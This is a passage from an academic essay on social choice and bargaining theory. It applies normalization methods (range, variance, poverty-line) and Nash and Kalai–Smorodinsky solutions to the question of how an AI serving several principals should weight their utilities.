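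The objection matters less for an AI with several principals than for moral philosophy. Principals who only want their preferences served can agree on a weighted sum without deciding what well-being is, and some principals, such as companies, may not have well-being at all. But the objection becomes serious when someone defends a set of weights as fair because it treats equal benefits equally, since that defense needs a measure of benefit, which choices among gambles may not provide.

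### Four replies

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that there was no independent scale of well-being for Harsanyi to overlook. Anyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was indefinite in much the same way before decision theory. People could say which life was better for someone, but the word did not fix a single scale for how much better it was. Harsanyi then made the word precise by choosing the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

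Greaves considers a few rival scales, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states of mind. But there may be many such levels between two states that differ little in importance. A scale based on preferences or judgments about gambles is at least connected to how much is at stake. This plausibly defends Harsanyi's choice of scale for each person, though Greaves presents the claim about meaning as tentative. The defense doesn't help with the weights, and Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism.

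Fleurbaey and Mongin instead assume that an independent measure of well-being exists. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove from these assumptions that each person's well-being must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility after all.

The case of the cautious Alice and Bob shows why. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving Alice 100 and Bob 0, giving Alice 0 and Bob 100, and giving each of them 50. By the independence condition, a coin flip between the two unequal outcomes is as good as 50 each. But the flip gives each of them an expected utility of only 5, against √50, or about 7.1, for the sure 50. Both strictly prefer the equal outcome, so the utilitarian violates the Pareto condition. The utilitarian can avoid this only if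 each person's well-being rises at a constant rate with their utility.

The proof is sound, but a defender of Sen can reject the assumption it depends on. Perhaps someone who adds up well-being should sometimes disregard how cautious people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognize that one can reject Harsanyi's premises this way, but they argue that the dispute would then be about those premises and no longer about whether the theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism. They also acknowledge that the weights in their result may be unequal.

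Caradonna and Raines defend expected utilities on different grounds. They show that if a group's preferences are varied enough, the only utility scales that can share a common unit are expected utilities, their logarithms, and a family of mixtures of the two. Expected utilities are therefore less arbitrary than Weymark's critique suggests. But the other scales remain possible, and choosing one of them can change the policy. Adding logarithms, for example, ranks options in the same way as multiplying expected utilities, which can favor a different policy than adding them.

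Broome's own view, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), would remove the problem of comparison. Broome holds that when we judge that a benefit to Alice counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit, so we don't have to compare the benefits before making the ethical judgment. We can then choose the units so that every weight is 1, and the total of people's good equals the general good by definition.

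This may work for a ranking that expresses a considered moral judgment, but it works poorly for one that comes from a negotiation. If a powerful state obtained ten times the weight of a weak one by threatening war, it would be odd to conclude that its citizens' benefits were ten times as large. Broome's approach also makes it hard to accuse an AI of bias, because a bias in Alice's favor would look the same as a discovery that she gains more. So Broome explains what a comparison of benefits might consist in, but not which comparison the principals should make.

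Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem needs comparisons of well-being between people. Broome thinks they are implicit in the requirement that the group rank every pair of options, since in some pairs one option is better for Alice and worse for Bob. Mongin thinks no single premise is clearly responsible for them. Nebel (2021), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, agrees with Harsanyi that the theorem supports a broadly utilitarian view even if such comparisons are impossible. If Nebel is right, the group still needs an exchange rate, but the rate need not reflect a fact about who gains more.

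### Finding the weights in a group's choices

Weights can't be separated from units because the group is assumed to maximize expected utility. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen keeps that assumption for individuals but relaxes it for the group. The group has a set of possible weights and values each option using the weights from that set that give the lowest weighted total of individual utilities.

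For example, let Alice's weight range from 0.4 to 0.6, with Bob's making up the rest to 1. The AI then maximizes the smaller of

0.4x + 0.6y and 0.6x + 0.4y.

In effect, whoever is worse off gets the weight of 0.6. While Alice is ahead, the AI will take one unit from Bob only if Alice gains at least 1.5. Once she falls behind, a gain of about 0.67 is enough. The exchange rate jumps where x = y, and someone who watched enough of the AI's choices could find the jump. It marks the outcomes where the AI treats Alice and Bob as equally well off, which puts their utilities on a common scale. If we multiplied Alice's numbers by ten, the jump would occur at x = 10y, and no set of weights that sum to 1 would reproduce the AI's choices. An ordinary weighted sum has no such jump because its exchange rate is the same everywhere.

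Mononen proves that the utilities and the set of weights can be identified whenever any transfer that helps one person and hurts another would change the group's valuation in at least some situation. The proof also requires the utility functions to be independent in the way that Carol's was not. The identified set is the smallest one that fits, since a larger set may include weights the group never uses. Among mixtures of average utility and the worst-off person's utility, only the pure average, with no concern for the worst-off, prevents identification. Mononen therefore calls utilitarianism a "knife-edge case".

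In practice the edge may be fairly wide. With two people and only 1 percent of the concern on the worse-off one, the weights are 0.505 and 0.495. The exchange rate jumps by about 4 percent, which would be hard to detect in the choices of a real committee or AI. The method also relies on the convention that the weights in each combination sum to 1. Under that convention, a jump in the exchange rate means that Alice and Bob are equally well off. A critic could instead read the jump as the point where the AI's bias changes, much as Weymark questioned the choice of expected utilities. Mononen notes that it is an open question whether the method extends to other kinds of group preference.

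The group must also give up the independence condition whenever its members' interests conflict. In Diamond's case of the indivisible good, the AI above scores 0.4 if it gives the good to either member and 0.5 if it flips a coin. The higher score for the coin flip allows for a fair chance, but it brings back the problem of what the AI should do after the coin has landed. Also, the method can recover weights only from preferences that a group already has. Two states still designing their AI have no group choices to observe, so they must first decide how much one state should sacrifice for a given gain to the other.

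## Equal weights after putting utilities on a common scale

The two states could settle the exchange rate in advance with a *normalization*, a formula that fixes the zero point and unit of every principal's utility function in the same way. Once a treaty specifies the normalization, "equal weights" has a definite meaning, and equal standing requires giving the two states equal weights.

### Range and variance

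The simplest normalization gives each principal's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. If u is the principal's utility function on any scale at all, the normalized utility of an option x is

r(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

Multiplying u by ten or adding ten to it leaves r unchanged. The AI then maximizes the plain sum of everyone's r. This gives each principal's original utility a weight of 1 divided by the gap between the utilities of that principal's best and worst options. On the quarter circle, the AI picks (0.71, 0.71), whatever units Alice and Bob started with.

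*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave this method its usual name. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) traces the idea back to a remark that Kenneth Arrow credited to Abraham Kaplan in 1951.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) argue for equal weights by comparing strengths of preference on the normalized scale. Suppose Alice finds plan p exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of her best option and a 30 percent chance of her worst, so its normalized utility for her is 0.7. If plan q has a utility of 0.4 for her, her strength of preference for p over q is 0.3. Suppose also that Bob prefers q to p by 0.3 and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom then requires the group to be indifferent. If the weights are a and b, then 0.3a − 0.3b = 0, so a = b. The argument adds only this axiom to Harsanyi's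 premises and needs only one profile of preferences, though Mongin had thought that equal weights required comparing several. But the axiom is attractive only to someone who already accepts that 0.3 for Alice matters as much as 0.3 for Bob, which Karni and Weymark present as a moral judgment.

A second normalization uses the spread of a principal's utilities instead of the two extremes:

v(x) = (u(x) − m) / s.

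Here m is the average of the principal's utilities over all the options, and s is their standard deviation, which is the square root of their average squared distance from m. Every principal's normalized utilities then have a variance of 1. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in 2013.

The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose there are ten options. Alice wants one of them and is indifferent among the other nine, while Bob likes five equally and dislikes five equally. Under range normalization, getting a preferred option instead of one of the others is worth 1 to each of them. Variance normalization divides these utilities by their standard deviation across the ten options, which is 0.3 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, so the same gain is worth about 3.3 to Alice and 2 to Bob.

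Variance normalization also depends on how we count the options. Suppose option A is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, B is worth 1 to Bob and 0 to Alice, and C is worth 0 to both. A and B tie. Now list A twice, once with the building painted red and once with it painted blue. Alice's standard deviation rises to 0.5 and Bob's falls to 0.43, so B wins. Duplicates don't affect range normalization. To avoid the problem, the principals could agree on a probability for each option and use those probabilities to compute the mean and variance, but they would then have to negotiate the probabilities too.

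### Weakening Arrow's conditions

Most of the theoretical support for range normalization starts from an impossibility theorem that Arrow published in 1950. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that preferences about unavailable options must not affect the choice among available ones. No rule meets all these conditions. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also took *menu independence* for granted, their term for the assumption that the group's ranking of two options stays the same when other options become available or unavailable.

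Dhillon and Mertens avoid the impossibility by letting the group's ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. They describe the ban on this as the main thing they remove from Arrow's independence condition. Their weaker condition applies only to *redundant* options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. If people change their minds about such an option and it stays redundant, the group's ranking of the other options must not change. Börgers and Choo (2017, *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*) summarize the remaining axioms as a very weak monotonicity condition (roughly, that a person's support for an option should not count against it), anonymity (equal standing), and an intricate form of continuity. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. But the result does not cover people whose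 preferences are identical or exactly opposed, and two rivals who share an AI may well be exactly opposed on the matters they care about most.

Peitler and Schlag also cover those cases, with simpler axioms. They require the group's preferences to satisfy expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity. Adding both independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence would make the axioms inconsistent, so one of the two must be dropped. Peitler and Schlag give an example against each.

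The example against independence of irrelevant alternatives comes from Pearce and concerns five children. Under plan x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we look only at who prefers which plan, four of the five children favor x. We can see how little the extra toy matters only by looking at other outcomes, such as those in which one of the four dies. In the example against menu independence, which comes from Amartya Sen, a polite guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two.

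Both weakened conditions rely on the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds some lottery over that set exactly as good. Unlike with redundancy, the lottery can differ from person to person. A comparable option is therefore nobody's new best or new worst. There are two ways to use this:

- Keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, and require only that removing *comparable* options from the menu does not change how the group ranks the rest. The group must then maximize the unweighted sum of everyone's r, with each minimum and maximum taken over the available menu.
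- Keep menu independence, and require only that the ranking does not depend on people's preferences about unavailable options that remain *comparable*. The group must then maximize the same sum, with each minimum and maximum taken over all conceivable options.

The two theorems hold in both directions if there are at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people, or eight for Alice and Bob. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

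For two people, the proof of the menu version goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine a menu with just two options, one that is best for Alice and worst for Bob, and one that is the reverse. Swapping their preferences has the same effect as swapping the names of the options. Since neither swap may matter, the group must be indifferent.
2. Take the real menu and add two such options, each exactly as good for Alice and Bob as the best or worst option they already had. The two additions are comparable to the real options, so they do not change how the group ranks those. The real options are comparable to the two additions as well, so the group remains indifferent between the additions.
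3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximizes a·r₁ + b·r₂. One added option scores a and the other scores b. The group is indifferent between them, so a = b.
4. Remove the two extra options. The weights stay equal.

Requiring the rule to ignore redundant options, along with the other axioms, would not be enough to guarantee equal weights. Peitler and Schlag construct a rule with unequal weights that meets all these conditions.

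They recommend the menu version for negotiations, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. They recommend the version with all conceivable options for policymakers, who face a series of decisions and should be consistent across them. An AI that serves two states would be in both positions, because the states negotiate over it once and it then makes decisions for years.

### An option that nobody wants

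Suppose Alice values option A at 1 and option B at 0, and Bob the reverse. A and B tie. Now add an option Z worth 0 to Alice and −9 to Bob.

| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Normalized total without Z | Normalized total with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0 | −9 | – | 0 |

Bob's utilities used to range from 0 to 1 and now range from −9 to 1. Option A is nine-tenths of the way up that range, so it scores 0.9 for him, and A beats B by 1.9 to 1.0. The presence of Z has cut Bob's weight to a tenth of Alice's, even though nobody prefers Z to B and the AI will never choose Z. Alice could therefore gain by proposing options that would be terrible for Bob, without threatening to carry them out. Variance normalization does not help, because Bob's weight also falls to about a tenth of Alice's under that method if the three options are equally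 likely. Karni and Weymark concede that such reversals are arguably an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism.

If the scale covers all conceivable options, the ranking no longer flips when Z becomes available, but only because Z counts against Bob even when it is unavailable. The tie returns if we also include an option Y that is worth −9 to Alice and 0 to Bob, since A and B then both score 1.9. The result therefore depends on whether the list of conceivable options contains equally bad disasters for both sides, so whoever drafts the list can favor one of them. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and they advise using one of their two rules and nothing in between.

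*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) offers a partial remedy, measuring each person's range over the Pareto frontier alone. Z then drops out, because B is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. But if Z were worth 1.01 to Alice instead of 0, it would be her favorite option and therefore on the frontier. Bob's range would again extend down to −9, and A would beat B by 1.89 to 1.

This is a particular problem for an AI that can create new options. Suppose again that A and B are the only options, and the AI then discovers an option N that is worth 4 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Alice's range quadruples, so A now scores only 0.25 and loses to B. The discovery could greatly benefit Alice, but it reduces her influence over every other choice by three-quarters. If the scale covers all conceivable options, she loses this influence even when N is too expensive to carry out.

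There may also be no best option. If more wealth is always better and a principal's utility rises without limit, range normalization would require dividing by infinity. Peitler and Schlag handle infinitely many options by assuming that each person has a best and a worst one among them. A treaty could instead fix the list of options at signing and keep the resulting weights permanently. The weights would then be stable, but for decades they would depend on which options the negotiators happened to think of when the treaty was signed.

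### Misreported preferences

The AI has to learn the principals' utilities, and a principal may lie about one plan in a way that changes how two others rank. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated systems that share out scarce resources, gives an example in which the ranking of two plans depends on the costs of a third. Two agents face costs of (2, 4) under plan x, (4, 2) under plan y and (3, 3) under plan z. After range normalization, x and y tie. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), x beats y, although the costs of x and y stay the same.

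Here is how Bob might exploit this. He and Alice have to choose a site for a shared laboratory:

| Site | Alice | Bob | Bob's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nairobi | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, Geneva wins by 1.7 to 1.5. If Bob pretends that Geneva is as bad as Singapore, Nairobi wins by 1.5 to 1. Bob gains 0.3 and Alice loses 0.5.

Supporters of variance normalization argue that it discourages such lies, and this is true in a simple model. Suppose Bob has no idea what Alice will report. He considers the three sites equally likely to win, and expects a site's chances to rise in proportion to how far his reported score for it exceeds his average report. His expected gain is then proportional to the covariance between his reports and his true utilities. Under range normalization, he does best to report 1 for every site he likes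 more than his average and 0 for the rest, so he would exaggerate how much he likes Geneva. Under variance normalization, his reports must have a variance of 1. Among reports with that variance, the truthful one has the highest covariance with his true utilities, so he has no reason to lie.

But this only holds if Bob doesn't know Alice's numbers. If he does, the false report works under variance normalization too. Alice's preference for Geneva over Nairobi counts for 1.22. Bob's preference for Nairobi counts for 0.72 if he is honest and 2.12 if he lies. Two states that have spent months negotiating over an AI will know a lot about each other's priorities, so the case where Bob knows Alice's numbers seems more realistic. An AI could try to infer the principals' preferences from their conduct instead of asking them, but then they would have a reason to act as if they had extreme preferences,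 or even to adopt them.

### Copied principals

With equal weights, a preference counts for more when more principals share it. If a company that is one of three principals splits into two subsidiaries with the same preferences, its interests count twice. Copying would be even easier for a principal that is a computer program. Marchant's *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* turns this feature into an axiom, requiring that any group, if replicated enough times, eventually outweighs everyone else. That is sensible if each member is a separate person with a separate claim, as when a million citizens outvote a hundred, but much less so if someone made the copies in order to win.

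Giving each set of identical preferences a single weight, shared among everyone who has them, would stop people from gaining weight by adding exact copies of themselves, but not by adding copies that differ slightly. Ten identical copies would have a weight of 1/10 each. If each copy then altered its preferences very slightly, and in a different way from the others, each would have a weight of 1. Dhillon and Mertens's continuity axiom rules out such jumps. Börgers and Choo note that, without it, the other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on the number of others with the same preferences.

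A treaty can avoid the problem by naming the principals and stating what happens to a principal's weight if it splits or merges. Normalization cannot do this because it starts from a given list of principals. The choice of list may matter more than the choice of scale. For example, if two states of very different sizes get equal weights, each citizen of the smaller state in effect gets much more weight than each citizen of the larger one.

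### Mild and desperate preferences

Range normalization gives the same weight to someone who barely cares and someone whose life is at stake. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about small gambles over $1. If the only question is whether a rich person or a poor one gets the dollar, each scores 1 for getting it and 0 for not, so the AI is indifferent between them.

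Some defenders reply that the critics have misunderstood the method. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, John Isbell and Uzi Segal both argued that it treats people's best options as equivalent because that is fair, not because it assumes those options are equally good for them. Karni and Weymark similarly cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration." On this view, if Alice can enjoy life ten times as intensely as Bob, that gives her no extra claim. The reply has some force, because the method prevents anyone from dominating the total by having, or claiming to have, enormous utilities. But it addresses differences in people's capacities, and the poor person in Luce and Raiffa's example needs the dollar more without having any unusual capacity.

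A better reply is to widen the range of options that the scale covers. In the case of the five children, the menu version gives a terrible result. Its scale covers only the two plans on offer, so each of the four healthy children scores 1 for the plan with the extra toy, which wins by four to one, and the AI lets the fifth child die. If the scale also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing, and the cure wins by nearly 5 to 4. These added outcomes are of the same kind as Z, the option that nobody wanted. Z's effect on Bob might be fair if his stake in B really is small compared with what he could lose. It is unfair if Alice could lose just as much and the list of options leaves out her disaster.

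Range normalization can also protect people whose losses would be outweighed if gains and losses were added up in money. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, it would be $30. Economists would usually compare the two arrangements by *consumer surplus*, the amount by which what buyers are willing to pay exceeds what they do pay. A single price raises total surplus, because the adults gain $18,750 and the students lose $7,500. Relative utilitarianism instead measures these changes as fractions of each group's range, which runs up to the surplus the group would have if the good sold at cost. The students lose about 0.19 of their range, while the adults gain only about 0.08 of theirs. If the two groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favors letting the monopolist charge different prices.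 It favors the single price if students make up less than about 29 percent of buyers.

### A scale fixed at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose matching utilities at a single point instead of at the extremes. They consider a single good, consumption, and choose a poverty line z. Each person's utility is then scaled so that one more unit of consumption at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone. If xᵢ is person i's consumption and uᵢ′(z) is the slope of that person's utility function at the line, the AI maximizes the expected value of

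u₁(x₁)/u₁′(z) + … + uₙ(xₙ)/uₙ′(z).

An example shows why they prefer this to range normalization. Suppose consumption can run from 0 to 10,000 and the poverty line is 100. Alice is cautious about gambles, with utility function √x, and Bob is neutral toward risk, with utility function x. Alice has 2,400 units and Bob has 10. After range normalization, another unit is worth about 0.000102 to Alice and 0.0001 to Bob, so the AI would give Bob's last 10 units to Alice. If utilities are instead scaled so that another unit at the poverty line is worth 1 to each person, another unit is now worth about 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, so the AI would give to Bob.

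This holds quite generally. Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that the AI maximizes expected utility and that nobody likes risk for its own sake. They prove that only sums of this form satisfy both strong Pareto and the condition that a transfer from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse if neither crosses the line. The best division of a fixed supply then brings everyone up to the line if there is enough, and otherwise leaves nobody above it. Range normalization, by contrast, gives one person nearly everything for some combinations of preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber also prove that favoring every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one conflicts with strong Pareto as soon as two people differ in their attitudes to risk.

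The method also avoids several of the problems with range normalization. Adding a disaster like Z changes nothing, since only the slope at the poverty line matters, and nobody needs to have a best option. But people still have an incentive to lie, because someone below the line gains by pretending to be more cautious about gambles, and someone above it gains by pretending to be less cautious.

Its main limitation is that the principals must share a good that everyone wants more of, and must agree on a line. The method therefore suits an AI that distributes income among citizens much better than one that serves two states with claims to the same island. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that "consumption" could stand for a broader index of well-being, as long as the index respects each person's own preferences and transfers of whatever it measures are desirable. Rival states would have to agree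 on that index before they could use it to set their weights.

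## Weights implied by bargaining

Normalization depends only on what the principals want, not on what each could do without the others. A state that would do better with its own AI has no reason to sign a treaty just because it scales utilities fairly. In bargaining theory, a solution is a point on the Pareto frontier chosen in light of what each principal would get without an agreement. We can then work out which weights would have led the AI to the same point.

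### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who have more than one way to cooperate for mutual benefit. The problem is defined by the set of utility pairs they can reach by agreement and the *disagreement point* d = (d₁, d₂), the utilities they would get if they reached no agreement. The set is convex because they may agree on lotteries. Nash assumed that both people are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

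Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair in every such problem. The rule had to meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: no other reachable pair is better for both.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of someone's utility function does not change the agreement.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after Alice and Bob swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose some agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

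The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's conditions, but it concerns which agreements are available, so it is closer to what Peitler and Schlag call menu independence.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the pairs that leave neither person below the disagreement point, it picks the one that maximizes the product of their gains,

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

Nash's proof is short:

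1. Shift both scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and stretch them so that the pair with the largest product is (1, 1).
2. No reachable pair can now have a sum above 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) toward it would raise the product above 1.
3. The region therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between Alice and Bob and has one side along the line x + y = 2. If every pair in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1).
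4. The real region is smaller than the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is the solution there too.

Step 2 already contains a set of weights, because the pair that Nash's rule picks also maximizes the unweighted sum of utilities on the stretched scales.

### From the agreement to the weights

A more general version of the rule gives the principals exponents a₁ and a₂, which sum to 1, and maximizes

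(x − d₁)^a₁ · (y − d₂)^a₂.

The exponents can represent differences in bargaining power that don't come from the disagreement point. For instance, if two sides take turns making offers and both prefer to agree sooner, the more patient side gets the larger exponent.

To find the implied weights, take the logarithm of the product, which has its maximum at the same pair. A small step along the frontier changes Alice's utility by dx and Bob's by dy, and it changes the logarithm by

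a₁/(x − d₁) · dx + a₂/(y − d₂) · dy.

At the best point on a smooth frontier this must be zero. A weighted sum of utilities changes by w₁dx + w₂dy, which must also be zero at its own best point. The two conditions coincide if each principal's weight is proportional to

aᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ),

the exponent divided by the gain. Since the region has no dents, the agreed pair maximizes this weighted sum over the whole region.

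On the quarter circle, the rule gives these results:

| Disagreement point | Exponents | Agreement | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.61, 0.39 |
| (0, 0) | 2/3, 1/3 | (0.82, 0.58) | 0.59, 0.41 |

In the second row, Alice could get 0.5 without Bob. Maximizing (x − 0.5)y along the curve gives 2x² − 0.5x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.84. Alice gains 0.34 and Bob gains 0.54. The reciprocals of these gains are about 2.91 and 1.86, which give weights of 0.61 and 0.39 when scaled to sum to 1. Alice's better alternative raises her utility by 0.14 and lowers Bob's by 0.17.

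The third row shows that an exponent differs from a weight. An AI that gave Alice a *weight* of 2/3 would choose (0.89, 0.45), which is considerably worse for Bob than the agreement with an *exponent* of 2/3. A treaty that gave one state "two-thirds of the influence" would have to specify whether that was a weight or an exponent.

Each implied weight is a principal's exponent divided by their gain, so measuring their utility on a larger scale increases the gain and lowers the weight in proportion. No one has to agree on a normalization first.

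Nash's example involves two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash chose, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so each unit of Jack's utility must count 12/5 = 2.4 times as much as a unit of Bill's. These weights reproduce the trade, good by good. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it goes to Jack when his units count 2.4 times as much, but would stay with Bill under equal weights. Bill keeps a box worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. Any ratio between 2 and 3 would give the same trade, because the solution lies at a corner of the frontier.

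### Equal gains and the largest total

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) made the choice of utility scale part of the solution. In Shapley's solution, an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. For two people, this means that they gain equally in the scaled utilities and that their total gain is as large as possible. The final version of the paper appeared in 1969. The economist Menahem Yaari used the result in a 1981 comparison of theories of justice.

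Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the AI picks the pair (0.6, 0.8) on the quarter circle. If we divide Alice's utility by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.8, both gain 1. But an AI that maximizes the total on those scales picks (0.8, 0.6), so the original pair doesn't meet both requirements. On this curve only (0.71, 0.71) does, and in general only Nash's solution does.

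Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, compares the scaling factors to prices in a market. Suppose the AI starts at (0.95, 0.32), where the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and Alice and Bob can pay each other in an imaginary currency whose exchange rate matches those weights. The total is then worth 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.79, and an equal split gives each of them 0.395. Converted back into their own utilities, that is 0.53 for Alice and 1.58 for Bob. Bob can't get more than 1, so these weights are wrong and the AI must move in his favor. At (0.71, 0.71) the weights are equal, and an equal split gives Alice and Bob what they already have, so they don't need the imaginary currency to reach it.

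Shapley considered comparisons of utility between people an unsound basis for a theory of bargaining. In the summary of *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a reprint of the paper, he describes them instead as a "derivative concept" that enters through the solution. The implied weights depend partly on what each person could expect without an agreement. If Bob's prospects without an agreement get worse, his weight falls, even if his capacity for enjoyment and the urgency of his needs haven't changed.

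Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, reaches the same point by asking what someone would choose without knowing which person they will be. A utilitarian maximizes average utility across the people they might be, and an egalitarian maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person, the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person, and both need a common scale. Garrabrant sees some hope of finding the probabilities and zero points but has no independent way to find the scale, so he chooses the one on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree.

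He shows that such a scale exists. He starts with the policy that maximizes the average logarithm of people's utilities, weighting each person by their probability, and then rescales the utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1 under that policy. At 1 the logarithm has a slope of 1, so a small step toward any other policy changes the average utility at the same rate as the average logarithm. If the step raised average utility, it would also raise the average logarithm, which is already at its maximum. The policy therefore maximizes average utility. It also maximizes the lowest utility, because raising one person above 1 without pushing anyone else below 1 would raise the average.

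The choice of scale matters a great deal to a rule that adds up utilities and to one that favors the worst-off. In Garrabrant's example, Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, so he dominates the sum. Oscar the Grouch's utility barely rises whatever anyone does, so he dominates the rule that favors the worst-off. Neither dominates a product, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same constant and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

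With three or more people, the claim needs a stricter definition of equality. In a discussion below the essay, Garrabrant gives an example in which A's utility can't exceed 1, while the possible utilities for B and C form a quarter circle. If we scale A's utility down far enough, A is always the worst off, even at the maximum, so an egalitarian who looks only at the lowest utility accepts almost any division between B and C. To single out Nash's solution, we must also require everyone's scaled utilities to be equal.

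For two people, Rachmilevitch (2023) explains in *The Nash bargaining solution*, Nash's point always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. If we double Alice's numbers on the quarter circle, maximizing the total gives (0.89, 0.45) on the original scales and equalizing utilities gives (0.45, 0.89), while Nash's point stays at (0.71, 0.71). But suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide a pie that is worth 12, 6 or 1 to whoever gets all of it. The utilitarian solution gives it all to Alice. The egalitarian solution gives each person a utility of 0.8, which takes most of the pie for Carol. Nash's solution gives each person a third, so Bob gets a utility of 2, more than under either of the others. Nash's solution can therefore fairly be called "a compromise between efficiency and equality" for two principals, but not always for three.

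### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. It is the point on the frontier where each person gets the same fraction of the largest gain they could make without pushing the other below the disagreement point. With a disagreement point of (0.5, 0) on the quarter circle, Alice could gain at most 0.5 and Bob at most 0.87. Each gets about 65 percent of that maximum at the solution, which is (0.83, 0.56) and has implied weights of 0.59 and 0.41. Nash's solution was (0.84, 0.54), so the choice between the two hardly matters here.

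The choice of solution matters more when the set of options changes. Suppose an AI can give Alice and Bob utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery over these, and they get nothing without an agreement. Both solutions pick (0.75, 0.75). A new technology then makes (1, 0.7) possible. For any utility Alice might get, Bob can now get at least as much as before, and often more. Yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), which leaves Bob worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.77, 0.77). Its axioms replace Nash's independence condition with a monotonicity condition that rules out losses like Bob's.

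Critics of the independence condition argue that removing an option can change the balance of bargaining power even if nobody would have chosen that option. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, keeps the condition only when removing options leaves each person's highest attainable utility unchanged. This yields a family of solutions, with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other. Each solution multiplies people's utilities, measured as fractions of their maximums, with exponents that can vary from one option to another. The solutions behave like an arbitrator who asks several inequality-averse experts to score each option and then uses the highest score.

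Aumann defends the independence axiom with a story about a committee choosing a speaker. After long discussion, the members chose a candidate he calls Adams. Aumann then remembered that another candidate, Brown, could not have come anyway, and suggested reopening the discussion. The others, all eminent theorists who knew the objections to the axiom, laughed at the suggestion. Aumann grants that the axiom is unconvincing if a solution is meant to be the average of what might happen, but he finds it compelling when the solution is meant to be a group decision or an arbitrated compromise.

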